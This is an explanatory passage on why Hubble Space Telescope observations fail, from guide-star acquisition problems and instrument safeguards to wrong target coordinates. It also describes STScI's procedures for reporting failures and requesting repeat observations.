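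In August 1995 an image of Mars appeared on a calibration exposure that should have shown only the light of a lamp. According to STScI's *Monthly Observatory Report* (1995), staff compared the commands with the telemetry and found almost no discrepancies. They eventually worked out that the camera's two shutters had both been open while a calibration mirror moved into place. The mirror took 12 seconds to move, and for a few of those seconds the camera was exposed to Mars.

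Onboard safeguards could also make a small failure worse. On 4 December 1995, according to STScI, Hubble lost its guide stars while observing Chiron, an icy body in the outer solar system. It had not recovered them when the next observation began, so the software kept the door of the Faint Object Spectrograph closed. Hubble later found them again, but the door stayed closed for the rest of the set, and the astronomers lost eight hours of observations. Staff suggested changing the software to check the guide stars separately for each observation.

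Later that month, nearly a week of almost continuous observing with the same spectrograph warmed the electronics that handled Hubble's science data. A week later, another instrument observed without a break for five and a half hours and raised the temperature of the electronics to 65.5°C, just above the warning limit of 65°C. Although each observation could be scheduled, STScI concluded that staff needed to watch long, uninterrupted observations more closely.

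STScI does not attribute any of these errors to SPIKE, although the wrong roll angle could have come from almost any stage. Most involved details that SPIKE was not designed to handle. By 2002 Taylor and colleagues were describing the command loads as "exceptionally clean", but their abstract gives no error rate.

### Guide stars and wrong coordinates

An observation can fail even when its command load is correct. In its current guide, STScI lists guide star problems, instrument faults and safe mode as causes, but does not say how many failures each accounts for.

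Burley and colleagues identify double stars as the most common reason Hubble fails to acquire its guide stars. Miller and colleagues had foreseen the problem with double stars in 1988.

The reported failure rate has varied widely. In August 1994 Hubble failed to acquire its guide stars once in 447 attempts. In another 19 attempts it fell back to a less precise form of tracking, and 11 of these involved the same pair of stars. STScI's *Guide star acquisition statistics* for another month list 79 failures in 417 attempts, or 19 percent, but STScI warned that these figures might be wrong because a tape recorder fault had left gaps in the telemetry.

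Dallas and Siebert (2024), in *Safety Acquisitions*, studied how guide-star problems affected the STIS spectrograph between September 2018 and September 2023. Guide stars alone normally let Hubble point STIS to within about 0.35 arcseconds, but many observations use a slit 0.2 arcseconds wide. STIS therefore takes a few images of the target at the start of the visit, and Hubble uses them to centre the target to within about 0.01 arcseconds.

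STIS misses this step if Hubble has not found its guide stars in time. This happened in 113 visits, about 5 percent of those that included the step. The rate ranged from 3 to 9 percent over six-month periods. Dallas and Siebert attribute a peak in 2021 to a faulty fine guidance sensor and another in 2023 to a faulty gyroscope.

The study began after Hubble missed the step that centres the target during a six-orbit observation of a supernova. Hubble found its guide stars at the start of the second orbit and carried on with the stored commands, which did not include another attempt at centring. It took data for the remaining five orbits, but nobody could be sure that the supernova was in the instrument's slit.

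Of the 113 affected visits, 59 lasted more than one orbit. Hubble never found its guide stars in 23 of these and took no data. It recovered them by the second orbit in 28, and later in the other eight. Dallas and Siebert therefore suggest that astronomers consider repeating the centring step in a later orbit if they cannot observe the target again.

This extra step takes about six minutes of observing time. If long visits miss the first step as often as short ones, repeating it in the second orbit would help only about one visit in 40. That may be worthwhile for a supernova that will soon fade, but most astronomers can ask for a repeat observation instead. The decision depends on the science, so Dallas and Siebert leave it to the astronomer.

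Other failures begin with the information astronomers supply. In the February 1994 *TIPS*, a summary of work with Hubble's instruments, Keyes (1994) reported two successive failures in one program. The astronomers had given the wrong coordinates both times. STScI's *Monthly Observatory Report* for September 1994 describes four cases in which the Faint Object Spectrograph failed to find its target. Two targets were fainter than expected, one had the wrong coordinates, and the fourth case had a different cause.

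SPIKE cannot detect an error in a target's coordinates if the wrong position is close to the right one. If an astronomer's coordinates are off by one arcminute, a sixtieth of a degree, the Sun constraint is almost unchanged and guide stars may still be available. SPSS and Goddard's staff can then prepare valid commands for observing an empty patch of sky.

### Asking for a repeat

Hubble keeps to its schedule after a failure. If it cannot find the guide stars for one visit, it continues with the next at the planned time. STScI usually notifies the astronomer within several days. In notices about STIS observations, STScI asks the astronomer to download the data and check whether the target was as bright as expected and whether anything else looks wrong, according to its *What To Do When You Get an Exception Report for STIS*.

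STScI does not reschedule a failed observation unless the lead astronomer explicitly asks. According to STScI's *Hubble Observation Problem Reporting*, astronomers use the same form to report problems with scheduling, execution and data processing. The form goes to the program coordinator, the contact scientist and an analyst who handles these reports. STScI investigates before deciding and replies within a month.

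The Telescope Time Review Board's policies usually allow a repeat if incorrect information from STScI caused an observation to fail. They exclude snapshots, and normally rule out a repeat if the failure was caused by an instrument mode that STScI does not officially support. An astronomer whose program is nearly complete may still get a repeat if the missing data are uniquely important. When STScI repeats an observation, it makes the original data public, so the astronomer loses exclusive use of them.

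Some failures have no clear cause, and STScI's data quality checks may miss them. An astronomer who finds one has 90 days to report it.
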